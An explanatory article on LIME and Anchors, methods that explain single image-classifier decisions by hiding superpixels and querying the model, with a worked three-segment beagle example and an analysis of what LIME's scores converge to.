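# LIME and Anchors explanations of image classifiers

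## What does it mean to explain one image classification from the outside?

LIME and Anchors are two methods for explaining a single decision of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture a label such as "beagle" or "acoustic guitar". Without looking inside the classifier, both methods cut the picture into patches, hide some of them, run the classifier on the altered picture and record how its output changes. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, uses these records to give each patch a number. Anchors uses them to find a set of patches that is enough to keep the label the same, almost regardless of what happens to the rest of the picture.

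Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), presented at KDD, a data-mining conference. They introduced the other method in *Anchors* (2018), presented at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, and offered it as a fix for a fault in explanations like LIME's.

### The classifier as a black box

To a computer, a greyscale picture is a list of brightness values, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three such lists, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function from these numbers to probabilities, one for each label. For one photograph in the LIME paper, Google's Inception network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME explains each of these probabilities separately. Ribeiro and colleagues write f(x) for the probability that image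 x belongs to the class being explained.

A black box is a classifier that one can use only by giving it an image and reading the probabilities it returns. Each such run on an altered image is a query. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a black-box method that needs no access to the model's internals or its gradient (the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes). The method also assumes no convenient property of the function, such as that showing more of the image can only raise the probability.

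The term "black box" describes how someone accesses a program, not what kind of program it is. A developer who has every parameter of a network may still choose to treat it as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give three reasons for doing so in their short position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A team can replace its classifier with a better one and keep the same style of explanation. It can compare two very different classifiers on equal terms. And the explanation can use units that a person understands, even where the classifier works with internal quantities that nobody can read. They also acknowledge drawbacks. Certain legal or ethical settings may require an exact account of how a decision was made, which querying cannot supply, and an explanation is harder to act on without access to the classifier's internal workings.

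### Local and model-agnostic

LIME and Anchors are both model-agnostic, local explanation methods. A model-agnostic method works on any classifier because it uses only the relation between inputs and outputs. A model-specific method, such as mapping the activations inside a neural network, depends on how the model is built. A local method explains one prediction for one image, whereas a global method describes a model's behaviour in general or over a whole dataset. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, uses these distinctions and classifies LIME as local and model-agnostic.

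The argument for explaining a classifier locally is that its whole function is too complicated to summarise, while its behaviour close to one image may be simple enough to state. Here, the images "close to" the original are altered copies of it. Ribeiro and colleagues want an explanation to be locally faithful, meaning that it matches what the classifier does on those copies. They warn that local faithfulness does not guarantee faithfulness elsewhere, since a feature that matters a great deal across a dataset may be irrelevant to a given image, and vice versa. An explanation of one beagle photograph is therefore not, by itself, evidence of how the classifier will treat another.

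### Why single pixels make poor units

Pixels are the obvious units for such an explanation because they are the classifier's input. *Learning a Classification Model for Segmentation* (Ren and Malik, 2003), a paper about dividing pictures into objects, gives two reasons against working with them. Pixels are a by-product of storing a picture as a grid rather than natural entities, and even at moderate resolution there are so many that computing over them becomes intractable.

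The number of pixels is also a problem for the reader of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the classifier made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

The method is also limited because every fact about the classifier has to come from a query. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, studied this limit for methods that hide parts of an input at random. They used a standard test photograph of an astronaut and replaced the trained network with a simple function that sums the brightness inside the face region and adds some noise, so they knew the right explanation beforehand. With 800 queries, an explanation over roughly 10,000 pixels failed to locate the face, but one over about 60 larger patches located it. They then fixed the number of queries at 300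 and varied the number of patches. The match with the true explanation stayed good with well under 150 patches, dropped quickly as the number approached 300, and eventually fell towards zero. The function is far simpler than a real classifier, so these figures will not carry over exactly, but there is little reason to expect a real network to be easier to explain.

### Superpixels, masks and perturbed images

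The larger patches are superpixels, also called segments. A superpixel is a connected patch of similar pixels that a method treats as one unit. Ren and Malik introduced the term, but the idea of grouping pixels this way was older, according to *Superpixel*, the web page that accompanies their work. According to the same page, dividing pictures of 240 by 160 pixels (38,400 in all) into 200 superpixels still reproduced about 90% of the object boundaries that people had drawn by hand, to within two pixels.

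There is no single correct way to divide an image into patches. Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026) compare 31 superpixel methods in *SUPERVISE* and explain that following the edges of objects closely tends to conflict with keeping patches regular in shape. They also note that some methods produce patches in several pieces, even though connectedness is part of the definition. In LIME and Anchors, the units of an explanation are therefore chosen by whoever sets up the segmentation, not by the classifier.

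A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one entry per segment of the image, in which 1 shows the segment and 0 hides it. For an image with three segments, the mask (1, 0, 1) shows the first and third and hides the second.

Hiding needs some care, because a classifier expects a value for every pixel and has no input that means "nothing here". Something has to stand in the hidden segment's place, and that something is the replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write the step from mask to picture as a formula that applies to every pixel:

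new value = z × original value + (1 − z) × replacement value

Here z is the mask's entry for the segment that contains the pixel. The pixel keeps its original value if z is 1 and takes the replacement value if z is 0. In a colour picture, the formula applies to red, green and blue separately. The result is a perturbed image, a copy of the original with some segments replaced.

Suppose a hidden segment has four grey pixels with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. By default, LIME replaces every pixel with the segment's mean colour, so all four become 0.4. A user can instead choose one fixed colour for every hidden segment, such as black, which sets all four to 0. The Anchors paper lays another picture over the hidden segments, which produces images that Ribeiro and colleagues call "admittedly bizarre". With any of these choices, a mask of all ones leaves the original photograph unchanged.

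With d segments there are 2ᵈ possible masks, so three segments allow eight. Garreau and Mardaoui's example picture has 72 segments, which allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ masks. In practice, both methods therefore query the classifier on a sample of the perturbed images and estimate the rest.

Describing a picture by which segments are present also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so describing which segments are present or absent can't explain the label, however many queries one makes.

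### How much, or which are enough?

LIME estimates how much each segment of an image contributed to a prediction. It fits a simple weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on perturbed images and reports each segment's weight as its score. A segment has a positive score if its presence goes with a higher probability for the chosen class, and a negative score if the probability is lower. In the guitar photograph, the segments with positive scores for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which Ribeiro and colleagues took as the reason Inception had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

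The user may instead want to know which segments are enough for the predicted label. Anchors searches for a set of segments, called an anchor, whose presence keeps the label the same with at least a chosen probability (0.95 in the paper's examples) when the other segments vary. For a photograph that Inception labelled "beagle", the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. With those parts in place, Inception still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for some pictures in which an underwater scene or a human body covered the rest of the animal.

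Anchors reports only which segments belong to the anchor. It does not score or rank them, and it gives no measure of the other segments. A segment outside the anchor may well still raise the label's probability, but the label does not depend on it once the anchor is in place.

An image can have more than one sufficient set. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a related search for the smallest groups of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the classifier's original score when everything else is blurred, and a single image often has several such groups. By contrast, an anchor has to preserve only the label, which can stay the same even if its probability falls considerably. Kelly and Chockler distinguish the parts of an image that are sufficient for a classification from those that are necessary for it.

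### What Anchors set out to mend

Knab and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025. LIME's inventors had already pointed out that a reader cannot tell where its explanations apply, a weakness it shares with other explanations built from weighted sums.

Their example comes from text, where the units are words instead of segments. A classifier judges the sentence "This movie is not bad" to be positive, and LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. That weight is accurate for this sentence and small variations on it, but someone who reads the explanation may wrongly assume that "not" also counts towards a positive label in a sentence containing "not good". A list of weights doesn't show where it stops being valid. Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage, where coverage means the region in which an explanation holds.

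An anchor includes the condition under which it applies, so the reader knows when to use it. The anchor for the sentence above is the pair "not" and "bad". If a sentence contains both words, the classifier will almost certainly label it "positive". The explanation doesn't cover sentences that lack either word.

Anchors clarify where an explanation applies, but more narrowly for images than for text. The words "not bad" can appear in many other sentences, but a superpixel is a patch of one photograph and will not recur in the next. An image anchor therefore makes clear only which perturbed copies of its own picture it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their image perturbations gave some insight but cannot be used to compare explanations across images.

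### A classifier small enough to write out

An invented classifier makes it possible to check both kinds of explanation by hand. Its one image has three segments: the head of a dog (A), its body (B) and the grass around it (C). Each letter stands for 1 when the mask shows that segment and 0 when the mask hides it. The probability of "beagle" is

0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.5AB

and the label is "beagle" when this probability is at least 0.5. Someone with black-box access would never see the formula, but could fill in the whole table below with eight queries.

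| Head (A) | Body (B) | Grass (C) | Probability of "beagle" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | not beagle |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | not beagle |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | not beagle |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | not beagle |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | not beagle |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | not beagle |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | beagle |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | beagle |

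## How does LIME give each image segment a score?

LIME turns a table of masks and probabilities, like the one for the beagle, into one number per segment. For a real photograph, the table holds only a random sample of the possible masks.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues begin with a general statement of what they want from an explanation:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

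Here x is the image and f is the classifier's probability for the class being explained. A candidate surrogate model g takes a mask and returns a number. G is the family of simple functions that g may come from, such as weighted sums or decision trees. The proximity weight πₓ sets how much each perturbed image counts, and is larger for images close to x. The unfaithfulness L measures how badly g reproduces f on the weighted perturbed images. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum. The explanation ξ(x) is the g that minimizes the sum of unfaithfulness and complexity.

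The classifier f and the surrogate model g take different inputs. In a 2022 talk, Garreau and Mardaoui used a photograph of a trailer truck, which the Inception network receives as 268,203 numbers (299 × 299 pixels in three colours). The surrogate receives only 65 zeros and ones, one per segment. It is simple partly because it is a weighted sum and partly because its inputs represent segments instead of pixels.

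For images, Ribeiro and colleagues choose weighted sums as the family G. Write z for a mask, z₁, z₂ and so on for its entries, and x(z) for the perturbed image that the mask produces. The surrogate is then

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … , with one term per segment,

and its unfaithfulness is the weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled masks:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(x(z)) − g(z))²

The weight w₁ is the score of the first segment, w₂ that of the second, and so on. LIME sets Ω to zero if at most K segments have a non-zero score and to infinity otherwise. The general formula allows a gradual trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but this Ω imposes a hard limit instead. The user picks K, and LIME looks for the most faithful sum that uses at most K segments.

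### From one photograph to a thousand queries

Ribeiro also published LIME as an open-source Python package, and its default settings differ from the paper's in several places. The formulas below follow the package's code as of June 2025, and the June 2026 documentation lists the same default values.

The package first divides the photograph into segments with the quickshift algorithm. It then creates a table with 1,000 rows and one column per segment, and fills it with random zeros and ones. Each entry has a probability of 1/2 of being a one, which means the segment is shown, independently of the other entries. The package then replaces the first row with ones so that the sample includes the original photograph.

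Each row is a mask, which the package turns into a perturbed image by replacing the hidden segments, by default with their mean colours. It then runs the classifier on all 1,000 images and stores the probabilities. XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* shows a photograph of a parrot that a classifier recognises with a probability of 0.833. The probability falls to 0.648 in a perturbed copy that lacks the segments over the parrot's head, but hardly changes in another copy with less important regions hidden.

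Hiding segments can also raise the probability. Inception gave the original truck photograph a 35.2% probability of being a "trailer truck". Garreau and Mardaoui report probabilities of 1%, 4% and 55% for three of its perturbed copies. The third copy presumably hid at least one segment that had counted against the label, an effect that LIME records with a negative score.

A classifier returns probabilities for all its labels at once, so the same queries can be used to explain several labels. By default, the package explains the five labels with the highest probabilities for the original photograph, and fits a separate surrogate model for each.

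### How much each perturbed image counts

Before fitting, the package gives every perturbed image a weight:

π(z) = exp(−D² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25

D is the cosine distance between the mask z and the mask of all ones, and ν, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. The cosine distance between two lists of numbers u and v is 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|), where u·v is the sum of the products of their entries and |u| is the length of u as a vector. Suppose a mask shows k out of d segments. Its product with the all-ones mask is k, and the two lengths are √k and √d, so

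D = 1 − √(k/d)

As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, the weight therefore depends only on how many segments are hidden. Hiding a large segment in the centre of the picture lowers the weight as much as hiding a small one at the edge. The weight is 1 for the original photograph, about 0.87 when three quarters of the segments are visible, 0.50 when half are, 0.14 when a quarter are and 0.0003 when none are.

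These weights separate images near the original from distant ones less than one might expect, because the coin flips seldom produce a near one. With 72 segments, about 95% of the masks show between 28 and 44 of them, and the weights of those images lie between roughly 0.32 and 0.68. The chance that a mask shows 65 or more segments is less than one in a trillion. Apart from the original itself, the sample therefore contains almost no lightly altered photographs, and "local" here means something closer to "this photograph with about half of it covered".

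### Fitting the surrogate model

The package now looks for the intercept b and the scores w₁, w₂, … that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(x(z)) − b − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ − …)² + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …), with λ = 1

The intercept is the surrogate's prediction for an image with every segment hidden. The first part of the formula is weighted least squares. The second part is a penalty on large scores, which makes this a ridge regression and pulls all the scores slightly towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that the penalty hardly matters under the default settings, because the first part grows with the number of queries (1,000) and the second with the number of segments (around 100 or fewer). They therefore drop the penalty from their mathematical analysis.

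The package also returns two numbers that help users judge the scores. One is the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph, which a user can compare with the classifier's actual probability. The other is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, computed with the same weights as the fit. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect match on every sampled image. A low R² means that no weighted sum of these segments describes the classifier well on the perturbed images, even if the scores look plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, and suggest showing users the estimate of faithfulness.

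### The beagle by hand

The invented beagle example has only eight masks, so LIME can use them all instead of sampling. The classifier's probability for "beagle" is 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.5AB, where A (the head) and B (the body) are each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The grass, C, does not affect the probability.

Suppose first that all eight masks count equally and there is no penalty. Each segment is then visible in four rows and hidden in four, and the other two segments vary in the same way in both groups. In such a balanced table, the least-squares score of a segment is the mean probability with the segment shown minus the mean with it hidden:

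- head: (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45
- body: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35
- grass: (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9)/4 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9)/4 = 0

The mean of all eight probabilities is 0.375, and each segment is present half the time, so the intercept is 0.375 − 0.45/2 − 0.35/2 = −0.025. For the full image, the surrogate predicts −0.025 + 0.45 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.775, whereas the classifier's probability is 0.9.

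The error has the same size, 0.125, in every row. Its square is 0.0156 and the variance of the eight probabilities is 0.0969, so R² is 1 − 0.0156/0.0969, or about 0.84. The unexplained 16% of the variance comes from the term 0.5AB, which adds 0.5 only when head and body appear together. A weighted sum cannot represent that condition. The best fit adds half of the 0.5 to each segment's weight, raising the head's from 0.2 to 0.45 and the body's from 0.1 to 0.35.

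The default weights change the result. With three segments, they are 1 for the full image, 0.764 with one segment hidden, 0.240 with two hidden and 0.0003 with all three hidden. Least squares now leads to four equations, one for the intercept b and one for each score:

- 4.010b + 2.767(w_A + w_B + w_C) = 2.113
- 2.767b + 2.767w_A + 1.764w_B + 1.764w_C = 1.888
- 2.767b + 1.764w_A + 2.767w_B + 1.764w_C = 1.788
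- 2.767b + 1.764w_A + 1.764w_B + 2.767w_C = 1.306

The coefficients on the left are sums of weights. For example, 4.010 is the sum over all eight masks, 2.767 is the sum over the four masks that show a given segment, and 1.764 is the sum over the two masks that show a given pair. The values on the right are also sums, but each weight is first multiplied by the classifier's probability for that mask. The first line sums over all the masks, and the other three sum over the masks that show the head, the body and the grass, respectively.

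Subtracting the third equation from the second gives 1.003(w_A − w_B) = 0.100, so the head's score is 0.10 higher than the body's. Subtracting the fourth from the second shows that the head's score is 0.58 higher than the grass's. Substituting both differences into the first two equations gives scores of about 0.58 for the head, 0.48 for the body and 0.00 for the grass, with an intercept of −0.21.

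| Mask (A, B, C) | Classifier | Default weight | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.0003 | −0.025 | −0.21 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.240 | −0.025 | −0.21 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.764 | 0.325 | 0.28 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.240 | 0.425 | 0.37 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.764 | 0.425 | 0.38 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.86 |
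| (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.86 |

The surrogate now predicts 0.86 for the full image instead of 0.775, which is closer to the classifier's output. It is less accurate when the dog is entirely missing, where it predicts a negative probability because the regression doesn't restrict predictions to valid probabilities. The weighted R² rises to about 0.92, mainly because the rows with large errors have less weight.

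The ridge penalty has little effect on the scores. If 1,000 queries were spread evenly over the eight masks, a penalty of λ = 1 would lower the scores of the head and the body by less than 0.01 each. The choice of weights changed them by 0.13 even though the classifier stayed the same, so a LIME score is only meaningful together with the settings that produced it.

### Where the paper and the package differ

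Someone who reads the 2016 paper and then runs the package with its default settings is using two rather different versions of LIME.

| | Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME package, image defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of segments shown | drawn uniformly | result of one coin flip per segment |
| Distance | L2 distance for images | cosine distance between masks |
| Weight | exp(−D²/σ²) | exp(−D²/(2ν²)), ν = 0.25 |
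| Hidden segments | greyed out | replaced by their own mean colour |
| Segments in the surrogate | at most K, selected with Lasso | all |
| Fit | least squares, no intercept in the formula | ridge regression with λ = 1, with intercept |
| Number of queries | N, set by the user | 1,000 |

The sampling method makes a large difference. In the paper's scheme, LIME first draws the number of segments to show, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many at random. Images with nine tenths of their segments intact are therefore as common as images with half, and the sample ranges from nearly complete images to nearly empty ones. The package instead flips a coin for each segment, which leaves out images near either end of that range.

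The paper and the package also measure distance differently. The paper's formula uses L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences. Hiding a segment that closely resembles its replacement therefore adds little distance. In the package, hiding that segment counts as much as hiding any other. DEEL-AI's *LIME* documents a separate implementation that lets the user compute the similarity on either the images or the masks.

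Lasso is a regression that penalizes the sum of the scores' absolute values. With a very large penalty, all scores are zero. As the penalty shrinks, segments enter the model, and LIME uses this path to choose K of them. Testing every possible choice would be impractical, since there are more than 500 billion ways to choose 10 segments out of 72. LIME then discards the Lasso scores, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and refits the chosen segments by least squares. For the beagle with equally weighted masks, the head would enter first and the body second, while the grass would stay out.

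The package still offers the Lasso path as an option. By default, it allows up to 100,000 segments, more than any ordinary segmentation produces, so the surrogate model keeps all of them. If a user asks for six or fewer, the package instead adds segments one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises R² most.

Leaving out the intercept can change the scores considerably. Without one, the surrogate must predict zero when every segment is hidden. Fitting the beagle table with the package's default weights but no intercept gives 0.49 for the head, 0.39 for the body and −0.09 for the grass. The classifier ignores the grass completely, and the grass's negative score comes only from forcing the surrogate through zero.

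Some descriptions of the package do not match its code. Garreau and Mardaoui's talk gives the default number of queries as 5,000, but that is the package's default for tabular data. For images, the code and documentation both give 1,000. A comment in the image code says that hidden segments take the mean colour of the whole image, but the code below it computes a separate mean for each segment. A study that reports using "LIME with default settings" should therefore also name the implementation and its version.

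### Reading the scores

The LIME package's documentation uses a text example to explain how to read a score. A classifier gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Without these two words, the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. According to the package's introductory post, the classifier's actual output is close to this.

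The same subtraction is less reliable for the beagle. Hiding the head should leave 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32, but the classifier gives 0.2. Hiding the body should leave 0.42, but the classifier gives 0.3. Hiding both should leave 0.9 − 0.58 − 0.48 = −0.16, which is impossible for a probability, and the classifier gives 0.1. The scores rank the three segments sensibly, but subtracting them counts the joint contribution of head and body twice. Subtraction works in the newsgroup example because, as the post notes, that classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum near the message.

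A segment with a negative score often supports a competing label. The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so a segment that raises the probability of one label must lower the combined probability of the others. With the package's default fit, a segment's scores would likewise add up to exactly zero if they were computed for all of the classifier's labels.

Most users see a picture instead of the numbers. By default, the package selects up to five segments with the highest positive scores and returns the photograph with a map of those segments, which the user can use to draw outlines. A segment with a score of 0.001 can therefore appear beside one with 0.5, and their outlines look the same. The grass in the beagle picture has a score of about 0.004 before rounding, so the default display would outline it along with the dog. In a real run with random masks, chance would decide whether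 the grass scored just above or just below zero.

A user can also ask for both positive and negative scores. The package then takes the five scores with the largest absolute values and tints positive segments green and negative ones red. The strength of the tint does not reflect the score, so users have to look at the number to see how much a segment matters. VisuaLIME's developers, who offer an alternative package, call this colouring somewhat misleading because its intensity depends on the brightness of the image.

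### The guitar and the Labrador

For the guitar photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues set K = 10 and ran LIME on each of Inception's top three labels, "electric guitar", "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador". For each label, they showed the segments with positive scores and greyed out the rest of the picture.

The result is three different cut-outs of one photograph. All three can be correct, because each explains the probability of a different class. A segment on the dog can have a positive score for "Labrador" and negative scores for both guitars, so a display that keeps only positive segments would leave it out of the guitar cut-outs.

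Ribeiro and colleagues found the highlighted parts natural to a human eye. They argued that an explanation such as the fretboard increases trust in a classifier even when its top label is wrong, because it shows that the mistake is reasonable. The example gives this only limited support, because it is a single photograph and the cut-outs show neither the scores nor how well the surrogate models fitted. The fretboard is also a plausible reason that they recognised after seeing the picture, and acoustic guitars have fretboards too. A direct check would take one more query, with only the fretboard hidden, to see whether "electric guitar" loses more probability than "acoustic guitar".

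## What do LIME's scores measure?

The beagle's scores depended on the weights. For a real photograph, the scores also depend on the random choice of masks. To remove this randomness and find out what LIME is estimating, Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the values that the scores approach as the number of queries grows. They then calculated these values for classifiers simple enough to have an obvious right answer.

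### The limit behind the random sample

As LIME runs more queries, the averages in its least-squares equations settle down to averages over all 2ᵈ masks. Write E[…] for such an average, with every mask equally likely. Garreau and Mardaoui leave out the small ridge penalty and assume only that the classifier's outputs are bounded, which probabilities always are. They prove that the score of segment j then approaches

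wⱼ = (σ₁E[πf] + σ₂E[πzⱼf] + σ₃ Σ E[πzₖf]) / c

where the sum runs over every segment k except j. As before, f is the classifier's output, π the weight of the perturbed image and zⱼ the mask's entry for segment j. E[πf] is therefore the average weighted output, and E[πzⱼf] is the same average with only the masks that show segment j contributing. The constants come from three averages of the weights, α₀ = E[π], α₁ = E[πz₁] and α₂ = E[πz₁z₂]:

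- c = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁
- σ₁ = −α₁
- σ₂ = ((d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁) / (α₁ − α₂)
- σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂)

These constants depend on the number of segments and the kernel width, but not on the photograph or the classifier. For the beagle with the default weights, α₀, α₁ and α₂ are 0.501, 0.346 and 0.220. The formula then gives the head a score of 0.58, which matches the score from solving the four equations by hand.

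Garreau and Mardaoui also give an upper bound on the number of queries needed to bring the scores close to this limit, but the bound is far too large to be useful in practice.

The classifier's output f appears exactly once in every term, so the limit is linear in the classifier. If a classifier averages the outputs of two networks, each of its LIME scores is the average of the two networks' scores. A random forest averages many decision trees, so one could explain it by explaining each tree and averaging the results. This works only if the segments, replacements and kernel width are the same for every model. It fails if LIME keeps only the K best segments, as in the 2016 paper, because the best segments may differ between models.

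### With a wide kernel, the score is a difference of two means

The formula becomes much simpler when the kernel width ν is very large. All the weights are then 1, and LIME fits an ordinary regression to independent coin flips. Because the flips for different segments are uncorrelated, the score of each segment is its covariance with the output divided by its own variance:

wⱼ = (E[zⱼf] − E[zⱼ]E[f]) / (E[zⱼ²] − E[zⱼ]²)

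A coin flip has E[zⱼ] = E[zⱼ²] = 1/2, so the denominator is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Let m₁ be the mean output over the masks that show segment j and m₀ the mean output over the masks that hide it. Then E[zⱼf] = m₁/2 and E[f] = (m₁ + m₀)/2, and the numerator is m₁/2 − (m₁ + m₀)/4 = (m₁ − m₀)/4. Dividing by 1/4 leaves

wⱼ = m₁ − m₀

Garreau and Mardaoui write the same quantity as 2(m₁ − E[f]).

Cooperative game theory has a name for this number. It treats the segments as players and the classifier's output as the payoff of whichever group of players is present. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024), a paper on computing such scores faster, gives the Banzhaf value of player j as

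(1/2ᵈ⁻¹) × Σ [f(S and j) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over all 2ᵈ⁻¹ sets S of the other players. This is the average change in output when segment j joins, with every combination of the other segments counting equally, which is m₁ − m₀ again. The beagle's scores under equal weights, 0.45 for the head, 0.35 for the body and 0 for the grass, are its Banzhaf values. A wide-kernel LIME score therefore answers a rather specific question: how much would showing this segment change the probability, on average, if a coin flip decided whether to show each of the others?

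With a realistic number of segments, the package's kernel gives almost the same scores as an infinitely wide one. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares LIME's regression with the Banzhaf value numerically for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features and finds almost no difference at the default widths. Its kernel for images is somewhat wider than the package's actual default, because it divides the squared distance by 0.25 instead of 0.125. With three segments, the package's weights raise the head's score from 0.45 to 0.58. The weights matter less as the number of segments grows, because showing one more segment then changes an image's weight very little. With 30 of 60 segments visible, showing one more raises the weight by less than 6%.

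A segment that the classifier ignores always has a Banzhaf value of zero. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many hide-and-query methods into one framework, such a segment is not guaranteed a score of zero under arbitrary weights. That is why the beagle's grass scored 0.004 under the default weights, even with all eight masks in the table and no sampling noise.

### A linear classifier

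Garreau and Mardaoui's first test case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a fixed number and adds up the results. Write aᵤ for the classifier's weight on pixel u, xᵤ for the pixel's original value and rᵤ for its replacement. A pixel in segment j has the value rᵤ + zⱼ(xᵤ − rᵤ) in the perturbed image, so the classifier's output is

f(r) + Σ zⱼ × (the sum of aᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ) over the pixels in segment j)

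where the outer sum runs over all segments and f(r) is the output for the image with everything hidden. This is already a weighted sum of the mask's entries. Least squares recovers it exactly, whatever the kernel width, and the score of segment j is

wⱼ = Σ aᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ), over the pixels in segment j

For this classifier, the intercept and the scores add up to the output for the original photograph.

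If the four grey pixels from earlier (0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6) each have a weight of 0.5, replacing them with black gives the segment a score of 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. Replacing them with the segment's own mean, 0.4, gives a score of 0 because the four differences cancel, even though the classifier depends on these pixels just as much. This problem arises whenever the replacement resembles the segment.

Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten zero from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, using a linear function whose weights increased towards the lower right corner. Five runs of LIME matched the scores the formula predicted. One segment in the corner with the large weights scored zero because its pixels and their replacement were both black.

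### A shape detector

The second test case is a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. When hidden segments are replaced with black, hiding any segment that contains part of the shape makes the detector return 0. If the shape crosses p segments, the detector returns 1 only when the mask leaves all p of them visible.

When one of these segments is visible, the other p − 1 are all visible with probability 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, so m₁ = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. When it is hidden, the output is always 0. With a wide kernel, each of the p segments therefore scores 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, and every other segment scores 0. Garreau and Mardaoui again compared their exact formula with real runs on an MNIST digit, using 1,000 queries and the default settings, and found close agreement.

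If a shape fits inside one segment, that segment scores 1 and all others score 0, which is clearly right. Garreau and Mardaoui also consider it sensible that when a shape spans several segments, they share the score equally. They point out that the first segment's score halves even if only a sliver of the shape reaches into a second.

When segments share the score, however, their total shrinks as the shape crosses more of them. Two segments get 0.5 each, for a total of 1. Five get 0.0625 each, for a total of 0.3125, although together they still completely determine the output. In an image with 60 segments, LIME's default weights raise the 0.0625 only to about 0.07.

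This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.9 times the five-segment detector, plus 0.1 if a sixth segment is visible. Because the scores are linear in the classifier, the five segments get 0.9 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.056 each and the sixth gets 0.1. LIME therefore ranks the sixth segment first, even though hiding it in the original photograph would lower the output by 0.1 and hiding any of the other five would lower it by 0.9.

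Shapley values, also from cooperative game theory, keep the total fixed. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in output when that segment is revealed, with all segments revealed one at a time in random order. The detector switches on when the last of its p segments appears, and each of them is last with probability 1/p, so each has a Shapley value of 1/p. In the example with the sixth segment, the five would get 0.18 each and the sixth 0.1.

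| Segments crossed by the shape | LIME score of each (wide kernel) | Total | Surrogate's output for the original (detector gives 1) | R² | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The surrogate's output for the original image is (p + 1)/2ᵖ and its R² is p/(2ᵖ − 1). Both follow from the scores, and a user can notice the problem by checking either one. With five segments, the surrogate predicts 0.19 for a photograph on which the detector returns 1. With ten segments, only about one random mask in 1,000 shows the whole shape, so a default run provides almost nothing for fitting the surrogate.

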